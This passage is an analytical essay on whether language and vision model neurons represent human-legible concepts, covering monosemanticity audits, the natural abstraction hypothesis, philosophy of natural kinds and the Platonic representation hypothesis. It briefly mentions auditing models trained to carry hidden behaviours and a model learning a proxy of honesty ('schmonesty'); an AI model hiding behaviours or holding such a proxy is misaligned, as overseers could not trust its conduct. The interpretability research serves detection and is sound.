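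Cammarata proposes that the neuron responds to a pointed V shape. If so, it should also respond to things that are neither cats nor cars, and it does. The Hindustan Times mentions pool tables, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit the neuron, and a snail's shell and a dobermann's face don't activate it. These results show that the neuron doesn't respond only to cats and cars. The earlier search was too narrow because the researchers tested one unifying concept and treated its failure as evidence against all of them.

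The new description is still imprecise. A dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle, so its face isn't obviously less pointed than a fox's. Unless someone defines "pointed" before looking at the neuron's response, they can explain away any failure by saying that the thing pictured wasn't really pointed. A stricter test would gradually bend the V into a U in a single picture, leaving the rest unchanged.

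Comparing the neuron's responses to a cat's face and a plain V of the same size and angle would also help. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron is simply a V detector. If the neuron responds much more strongly to the cat than to the plain V, the V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron but doesn't fully describe what the neuron does.

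Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. Even an expert, then, can look at a neuron and wrongly conclude that it has no pattern. A description that comes to mind so quickly may also be wrong, so it needs checking on pictures other than the ones that suggested it.

Some of his other examples can be checked independently. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on base64 strings and some Bengali text, a mixture that looked arbitrary. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". A decoder's output doesn't depend on what the researcher hopes to find, so this is much better evidence of a single meaning than a theme someone has noticed in a set of pictures.

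### From 1.7% to 70%

Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL, and the Hindustan Times reports that he took a random sample of 500 neurons and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. He compares his results with those of the project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of the same model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

| Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
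| Ordinary models in the SoLU study | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| One-layer model, 2023 | blinded rating from 0 to 14 | median of 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | an automated description predicts the neuron's activity | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | one main job per pole | about 90% |

Part of the rise from 1.7% to 70% is due to better tools, and none of it is due to GPT-2 XL, which hasn't changed since 2023. GPT-4 wrote the 2023 descriptions, usually from a handful of passages, while the AI systems that now help Cammarata can run their own experiments. GPT-4 may well have missed patterns that some neurons already had.

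The rest of the rise may come from an easier standard. In 2023, a neuron counted only if its description scored well on simulation, and a neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. The 2023 result also depends heavily on the cutoff, since only about 0.3% of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how much interpretability has improved. Separating the effect of the tools from the effect of the standard would require scoring new descriptions of the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method.

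Comparing 1.7% with 90% is worse, because the figures also come from different models. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in his review of the reactions on his blog, thezvi, and thinks the essay is a solid contribution that people have overhyped.

The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the judgments are correct. Correcting for the error rates in the worked example would lower a raw 90% to 86% and a raw 70% to 29%. Nobody has published error rates for these audits, and they may be much lower than those in the example. Still, the example shows that lenient judging could inflate the GPT-2 figure more than the Qwen figure.

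### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He found the definition of a single meaning too loose and thought several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic.

Explaining why a neuron's meanings are related doesn't make the neuron legible if its description can't predict when it is active. Knowing how the "iy" neuron developed helps explain why it responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself". But someone told only that it detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself", and even someone who knew its whole history couldn't predict what it would come to respond to next.

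Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the thresholds chosen, especially for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on whether such related subjects count as one thing, and he included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. About 97% were not arbitrary mixtures in the sets he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, but he calls these samples relatively small.

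The superposition debate also depends on how features are counted. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must correspond to more than one feature. A neuron that responds to all kinds of car represents one feature if "car" counts as a feature, but dozens if each model of car does. Finding that most neurons respond to one broad category therefore can't show how many features the layer represents.

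Descriptions can also be long enough to fit almost any set of examples. One of Cammarata's neurons is described as tracking the smug satisfaction of buying something cheap that works better than the expensive version. The idea is easy to understand, but no language has a word for it and no researcher would have put it on a list of concepts to probe. If the description holds up on new text, the neuron is a legible representation that a search with human vocabulary would miss. Until someone tests it, the description's length is a reason for suspicion, because each added condition is another chance to fit the examples at hand.

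### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire replied to such doubts on 10 November with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and mostly avoided the question of whether a neuron means one thing. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activity into "modes" according to the role it plays in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

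AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The team switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
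- Models wrote new text from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least impressive, because random passages are easy to reject even with a description that is too broad. The second is better because simulated activity repairs damage only if it occurs in the right places and at roughly the right strength, and because the result concerns the neuron's effect on predictions as well as its inputs. However, the second result leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained and covers only the range of activity where descriptions work best.

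That restriction would matter less if weak activations had little effect on the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They take this as evidence that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether this holds more widely. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each one has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, models that use all of their neurons on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token went up, and the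 largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

This bears on Nanda's other worry, that researchers may understand much of what neurons do without being able to guarantee that they have the complete picture. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model selects for a token. If 2% to 4% of those 320 were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of the other Qwen model, each layer would have between 6 and 13 unexplained neurons on every token. A high average doesn't show whether those neurons do anything of interest. If larger models need more neurons per token, the number of unexplained ones could also grow while the percentage stays the same.

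### What a neuron adds

Most of these judgments start from the text that activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the running total that later layers take as input. So however varied the neuron's inputs are, it can only add more or less of the same vector, or its opposite.

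One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in both a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. Its automated description, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

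The 1% figure is encouraging, but it is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and the words "at once" exclude a neuron that helps with two unrelated facts on different occasions. The "John" neuron is also legible in a rather shallow way. Like the latent that is active on both "coffee" and "coffin", it deals with a string of letters, so it isn't evidence of whether the model has distinct ideas of a hacker's tool and an evangelist. For the argument about AI motives, a neuron that promotes the word "honest" would be much less useful than one that tracks whether the model is being honest.

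Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons for safety work, choosing them by their top passages, their descriptions and the concepts they add to the output. At detecting harmful text, the chosen neurons mostly beat searches for keywords or for similar passages, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples tended to do better still. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained to have them. Because these neurons were selected for the job, their success is weak evidence about the average neuron. It does show that some neurons pass the functional half of Freiesleben's test without a trained dictionary.

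Arora and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2026 by looking for circuits, the sets of parts that produce a behaviour. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's influence on the output and kept the most influential neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to a singular or plural subject. When the model had to name the capital of a given city's state, small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. SAEs had seemed necessary partly because people expected circuits of neurons to be too large to study, but these circuits were about as small as those made of latents. A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons, like SAE latents, may not correspond to human concepts.

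### Making people predict

Experiments on image models can avoid the problem of lenient judges. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely do. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the unit more, without having to name a concept. Each question has a right answer and guessing gets half of them right, so seeing patterns everywhere wouldn't improve a participant's score.

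The earlier correction is much simpler here because b is known to be 0.5. If people are right 80% of the time, and we assume they either recognise the answer or guess, they recognise it in (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%, of cases.

The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. None of the newer models was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, whose late layers Cammarata found almost unreadable. In May 2026, another study found that the features of vision foundation models, large networks trained for general use, were less interpretable than those of older supervised models.

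These results seem to conflict with the idea that modern networks are cleaner, but the experiments measure whether people can extrapolate from examples, whereas Cammarata asks whether the examples have one thing in common. A unit that responds to cats and cars could do very well on the prediction task, because a participant who has seen examples of both will pick the new picture with a cat in it. It would be worth running the same experiment on his retrained InceptionV1. If its last layer is as clean as he reports, people who have never heard of the V-shape theory should be able to predict what its units respond to better than they can for the original.

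## Why the structure of the world could produce recognisable concepts

How much a sample of latents or neurons should change someone's mind depends partly on what they expected before looking. If the world itself falls into groups, people and models may both come to represent those groups, just as two surveyors working separately will draw roughly the same coastline. This is a general reason to expect some legible representations in any system that learns about the world, and it is the idea behind Carlsmith's remark about joints in nature.

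### From Plato's carver to natural kinds

The metaphor comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates recommends dividing things into classes "where the natural joints are", and not breaking any part as a bad carver would. His example is madness, which he treats as a single thing with a left and a right side, like a body. He finds a bad kind of love among the parts on the left. It is much harder to tell whether madness or love has natural divisions than whether an animal's body does.

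*Plato's joints*, an essay on the anatomy behind the metaphor of carving nature at its joints, considers animal joints from a butcher's and a biologist's points of view. It argues that even an animal's body has no single natural division into skeletal parts.

Philosophers usually discuss joints in terms of natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a kind natural if the grouping reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions. Such groupings must be a small minority of all possible ones because, as David Lewis pointed out, any two things share infinitely many properties. A teaspoon and Neptune, for instance, share the property of being either a teaspoon or a planet. Lewis writes that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's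 *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). His clearest examples of natural properties, such as mass and charge, come from fundamental physics. These can't explain why a model would have latents for bridges or errors in code, so the argument about models needs higher-level joints.

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connected natural kinds to learning by asking what makes an observation count as evidence for a general law. One of his puzzles came from Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody concludes that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be blue. Quine thought people had an "innate flair" for natural kinds. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection gave us a sense of similarity that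 fits nature well enough for our expectations to come true, and that science later refines it.

Training could shape a model's concepts in a similar way, because groupings that lead to bad predictions increase the loss. But this pressure acts only on mistakes that come up in training. "Green" and "grue" make the same predictions until 2100, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. Carlsmith's "schmonesty" likewise matches honesty throughout training and testing. Anyone who expects a model to learn honesty instead needs a further reason, such as that honesty is simpler to represent.

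Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, gave an account that fits everyday categories better than Lewis's. On his view, a species is a cluster of bodily and behavioural features that usually occur together, and the mechanisms that keep them together, such as interbreeding, are part of its definition. No feature has to be present in every member. Some populations fall between an old species and a new one, and a definition that drew a sharp line there would misrepresent how species form.

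Clusters like this are useful to a learner with limited capacity. Suppose animals have ten yes-or-no features. A full description of how often each combination occurs takes 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, probabilities. If there are only two species, and the features vary independently within each, 21 probabilities are enough: ten for each species and one for how common the first species is. Representing species is therefore useful to the learner even if its data doesn't label them.

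Boyd also allows for kinds that are partly conventional. He thinks the definition of "gene" should contain little convention, while that of "fish fork" is largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State combines consent, which helps explain how people behave, with arbitrary details such as whether a member of the clergy was properly ordained. Ian Hacking had objected that social categories are not natural kinds, because people change in response to how others classify them. Boyd replied that this is an ordinary causal effect, so a category can help shape people's behaviour and still be a good basis for predicting it.

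Hacking (2007), in another essay called *Natural Kinds*, concluded that there is no such thing as a natural kind, though some classifications are more natural than others. That is enough for the argument about models, which requires only that some groupings be better for prediction than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes more thorough sceptics, who think differences in naturalness are merely human concerns projected onto the world. If they are right, any overlap between a model's concepts and ours needs another explanation.

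### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, turned the idea of joints into a hypothesis about learners. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

- For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
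- A wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

One of Wentworth's examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until an observer can no longer predict where a particular ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a useful summary contains these quantities. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. A sled's speed could conceivably depend on billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but perhaps a dozen are enough to control it.

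These examples make the first claim plausible for much of physics, but nobody has found a dozen variables that determine how an argument between two friends will go. The examples are also famous successes, so they raise the same worry about selection as a display of attractive latents does.

Legibility depends on all three claims. If every AI system found the same summaries but people used different ones, the systems would agree with one another and still be illegible to us. So measured similarity between models can't establish legibility by itself. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that this similarity is greater among more powerful models, and EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* finds it harder to interpret.

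### Natural latents and the biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise definition of a summary that different learners can share. In their work, "latent" has its older statistical meaning of an unobserved quantity that a learner uses to explain its observations. It does not mean an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what a learner observes. A quantity Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

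- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, neither part carries any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If the first run contains 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second. But if we already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, we would learn nothing about the second run from the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly.

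The coin's bias approximately meets the redundancy condition. In 1,000 tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so either run gives a good estimate of the bias. With runs of only ten tosses, the standard deviation would be about 14 points, and the two runs could easily give quite different estimates.

Other quantities meet only one of the conditions. The full list of results from the first run mediates trivially, since someone who has the list already knows everything about that run, but nobody could work out the list from the second run. Whether the coin favours heads is usually clear from either run, but it doesn't mediate. Someone who knew only that the coin favoured heads would still learn a lot about the second run from seeing 900 heads in the first. A natural latent contains only the information that the two parts share.

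Temperature is roughly a natural latent over distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable part reveals it, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one part from the details of another. Text is more complicated. Either half of a French novel reveals its language, but the halves also share characters, a plot and a style, so a natural latent over them, if there is one, would have to combine the language with all of these.

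### What the translation theorem proves

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Each latent has to account for all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out Alice's.

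In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent when Bob's latent is held at one value, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent can be a function of each one separately only if it is redundant.

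The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone tries to work out whether more than half of the first 1,000 tosses were heads. If they have seen only the second 1,000 tosses, their average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has an average uncertainty of at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair, for which the two runs may well have different majorities. The concept "favours heads" is therefore easy to translate except in borderline cases.

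These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob have to divide their observations into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. A natural latent also has to exist, and often none does. People and language models don't make identical predictions about text, so the theorem applies to them at best approximately, and only for observations about which their predictions nearly agree.

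The guarantee is also one-way. If Bob's latent is the full list of results, someone can work out Alice's estimate of the bias by counting the heads, but Bob may not have counted them. Similarly, a model could hold all the information needed to compute a human concept without having a neuron or direction for it.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that accounts for the dependence between the parts, so a predictor that can carry forward only a little information would tend to keep it. This intuition about learners is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

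### Codes, coordinates and mixtures

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's research programme in *Natural Abstractions*, two years before this theorem appeared. One of their criticisms was that earlier results often concerned infinite limits. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives over infinite distances would leave it out. The new theorem addresses this criticism by applying to finite data, and it also allows for errors.

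Another criticism that still stands is that information theory measures what a signal contains but not how hard it is to extract. Chan and colleagues give the example of a function, like those used in cryptography, that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but that function could be just as hard to compute as the reverse of a cryptographic one. The Othello studies found a mild version of this problem, since the colour of each disc was present in the activations but a linear probe couldn't read it. A real network probably avoids extreme cases because its later layers have to be able to use what its earlier layers compute, but the theorem doesn't include this constraint.

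The results also depend on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 on a line or both near −1. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe them by their midpoint and the gap between them. Only the midpoint then reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by assuming that the learners divide up their observations in the same way. That is a fairly mild assumption for text, because every reader gets the same words in the same order. It is harder to justify when comparing a model that reads with a person who sees and hears.

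Even if a model and a person share all their information about a subject, the model's individual features may not be legible. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals its speed s and temperature t, and also mixtures such as 0.8s + 0.6t and 0.6s − 0.8t. A model that stored these two mixtures would have exactly the same information as one that stored speed and temperature separately, and each version could be translated perfectly into the other. Yet a person who examined either mixture alone would probably be unable to interpret it. As Chan and colleagues point out, the theorems identify all the shared information at once and don't divide it into separate concepts.

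Wentworth expects natural concepts to be roughly discrete, so that most learners would use speed and temperature rather than some arbitrary mixture of the two. One piece of evidence is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be very difficult if every concept shaded into countless others. But this may only show that human brains divide up the world in similar ways. A better reason to expect discrete concepts is that speed and temperature have different causes and effects, so a learner that often needs one without the other would benefit from representing them separately.

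Chan and colleagues also noted that no theorem showed that training leads a network to use natural abstractions. They thought that intuition and examples gave substantial evidence for many parts of the hypothesis, but that the theorems added little. This is still a fair assessment for trained networks, since Wentworth and Lorell's only numerical example involves a coin. Few people are working on this problem, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole research agenda has between one and ten full-time workers.

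### Different senses, limits and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that learners share concepts mainly because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept "blue", however long it looks at the same scenes as a system with a colour camera. Mice need a concept for the vibrations of an approaching cat, and bees need one for the dance that tells them where nectar is. People have learned about the bees' dance, but it took years of study.

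The essay's main example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, in which an agent can turn pixels black or white. Suppose it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory could store a separate rule for every pixel and never represent either half. An agent that had to be compact would probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the agent instead scored points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, a compact solution would use "rim" and "middle". So what an agent learns on the same grid depends on its memory and its goal.

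Defenders of the hypothesis could add a condition for each of these cases, limiting it to learners with similar senses, environments, limits and goals. The essay warns that the limited hypothesis would come close to the claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

Wentworth replied in the comments that he fully accepts only one of these conditions, a similar environment. Learners with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful once their science was advanced enough. He also accepts that a failure to converge under different goals would count against the hypothesis, if the goals reward general abilities and the learners acquire them. A narrow agent like the pixel player may use only a few of the natural concepts.

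This reply keeps the hypothesis from becoming trivial, but it needs a measure of a learner's generality that doesn't depend on which concepts the learner forms. Otherwise, defenders of the hypothesis could explain away any unfamiliar concept by calling the learner too narrow. Language models are a fairly good test case, since predicting text requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. But they differ from people in ways that could matter. For example, a model with a very large memory has less need for compact summaries, so it might track details that a person would leave out.

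### What natural joints would lead us to expect

If the world has natural divisions, this raises only the prior probability that a model's representations are legible, before anyone has looked inside it. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether most of a model's features are legible, and this argument moves them to three to one in favour. Seeing 40 latents that researchers chose for being legible would then leave the odds at three to one, because researchers would be about equally likely to present such examples whether or not most features were legible.

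Joints also make some familiar examples less informative. A model would probably represent animals and chemical elements whether it shared human concepts in general or only those that correspond to joints, so finding these representations does little to distinguish the two possibilities. Honesty could be more informative. If the chance of finding a clear representation of honesty were 90% for a model that shares human concepts in general and 30% for one that shares only those corresponding to joints, finding it would favour the first possibility by three to one.

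The 30% figure is based on the assumption that honesty probably isn't a joint, which is debatable. A person's statements are a little like tosses of a coin. Either of two large batches of statements would show how often the person tells the truth, and someone who already knew this might learn little more about one batch from the other. Honesty also helps to predict what people will do, much as consent does in Boyd's example.

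But honest people make mistakes, and dishonest people can mislead others with true statements. Truthfulness, sincerity and reliability are different concepts that coincide in most ordinary cases. If honesty is a cluster of the kind Boyd describes, its boundaries will be vague, and the coin example suggests that translation is least reliable near them. So even if the world has a natural category close to honesty, a model's concept could differ from ours in the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

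Helpfulness is probably a worse candidate, because what counts as helpful depends on what the person being helped wants. Commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, disagree about the broader concept of goodness. One guesses that it is not a natural abstraction, though it might become one for a system that must predict people. Another suggests that our moral ideas suit social primates, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might have quite different ones. A third replies that concepts need not follow instincts, since people have the concept of complete altruism without being completely altruistic.

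Joints in the world also don't rule out alien features, because a model can represent the concepts we share and many others. A stronger version of the hypothesis, in which all capable learners draw on the same small set of concepts, would limit what else a model could contain. But nobody has shown this, and Chan and colleagues note that larger systems may track things in more detail than people can follow.

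### Concepts learned from human text

Language models can also get human concepts from their training text, whether or not those concepts match natural divisions in the world. People wrote most of that text using their own concepts. The distinction between a fish fork and a salad fork may be pure convention, but it helps a model predict the next words in an etiquette guide. Similarly, a model can learn about honesty from accusations, apologies and court transcripts even if honesty isn't a natural kind.

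*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains the overlap between learners' concepts by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they all needed to swim fast. But their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid look completely different because they hunt in the same seas without one. Learners may likewise converge because they have similar designs, data and pressures, even if other concepts would have worked as well. The post predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic and our idea of approximate objects, but would be more likely to share our concepts of apples, money and promises if they had studied Earth or learned from human data. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) similarly argues that current models converge on the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories present it.

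Such agreement can be fragile. An ordinary image classifier labels photographs of apples as people would, but a change that people barely notice can make it label one a toaster with high confidence. The post describes classifiers that researchers trained on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these classifiers usually took changes that made sense to people, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it looked like a snowy mountain. The match between a classifier's concepts and ours therefore depended on its design as well as on the images. Someone who tested only ordinary photographs could easily have missed the difference.

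One commenter objects that the pressures on learners are not especially human. Almost any learner needs to predict well and save time and memory, so convergence under those pressures would be quite robust. The argument is convincing for the concepts of solid objects and arithmetic, but less convincing for promises, which matter mainly to a learner that has to predict people.

The two explanations overlap for many concepts but not for all:

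| Concept | Does the world have a joint here? | Could a model learn it from human text? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | yes |
| A biological species | yes, with blurred edges | yes |
| Honesty | uncertain | yes |
| Fish fork | hardly | yes |
| A physical regularity that nobody has noticed | yes | perhaps, but not as a human concept |

Human text is a stronger reason than the structure of the world to expect today's language models to have a concept of honesty. Carlsmith relies on it when he argues that models learn early what people mean by the word. But a concept that comes only from text may be less stable. If a model's concept of temperature drifts, its predictions about the physical world get worse, and further training will tend to correct it. If no natural division in the world matches the concept of honesty, there is no similar correction once training stops rewarding the model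 for predicting what people write. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises a similar worry about goodness, that strong optimisation could exploit small differences between a model's concept and ours.

Learning from human text doesn't guarantee that everything a model learns is legible either. Text contains patterns its writers never noticed, such as slight differences in style between authors, and a model can predict the text better by representing them. Some of these patterns may be hard to describe even after someone finds them.

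More examples from ordinary language models will do little to show which explanation is right. Human writing is full of descriptions of the world, so we would expect a latent for temperature under either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers need to study systems that learned about the world from something other than human writing.

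## Tests that separate the world's structure from human training text

Researchers can test whether the world alone would produce the concepts that language models share with people by studying models that learned from photographs, DNA or games played against themselves. They can also look for concepts that people lack, since a model can't have copied those from us. People still influence these models, because they choose what to photograph and which genomes to sequence, and they invented the rules of chess, but this influence is much weaker than that of billions of human sentences.

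### Comparing pictures with captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so a network that learned enough from either should arrive at a similar representation.

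Huh and colleagues compared which items have similar activations in a vision model and in a language model, because the two models have different neurons and their activations can't be compared entry by entry. They gave Wikipedia images to the vision model and the matching captions to the language model, then found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Suppose k is 3, and a picture of a lighthouse is closest to pictures of a pier, a harbour and a chimney, while its caption is closest to the captions for the pier, the harbour and a lamp. Two of the three neighbours match, so this item scores 2/3.

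With 1,024 pairs and k set to 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two of every ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that models that could do more tasks were more alike. They suggest one possible reason, which is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.

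They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some training methods make the similarity between two items approximate, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This is high if a and b occur together more often than by chance. If every event corresponded to exactly one picture and one caption, pictures would occur together as often as their captions, and both models would learn the same similarities. But real captions don't match pictures one-to-one. "A red car" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph is equivalent to "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues give themselves.

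Their colour experiment comes closest to separating the world from human text. They arranged colours by how often the colours appear together in photographs, without using any words. The layout was roughly the one that language models learn from text, and both resembled human perception. But camera makers design sensors and image formats around human vision, so the photographs are not fully independent of it.

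Even a perfect score would not show that a model's individual features are legible, because rotating all of a model's activations together leaves every similarity unchanged. A model that stored a gear's speed and temperature as the two mixtures from the previous section would therefore match one that stored them separately, though a person could probably make sense of only the second. As more direct evidence about individual units, Huh and colleagues cite a study that found "Rosetta neurons" responding to the same visual pattern in a range of vision models.

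### How much of the convergence survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence is a side effect of larger networks. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), centres each model's table of similarities, treats it as a list of numbers, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. For n inputs and two networks that each have d neurons outputting pure noise, the score is about d/(n + d). That is 0.17 with five times as many inputs as neurons, and 0.89 with eight times as many neurons as inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck.

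To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, and zero if τ is 0.5 or more. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

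*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested the neighbour result on much larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, a photograph of a car may be closest to another car because the collection contains few cars. With millions, its nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same model of car. When the team increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, was still 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between images and text was stable when the team compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

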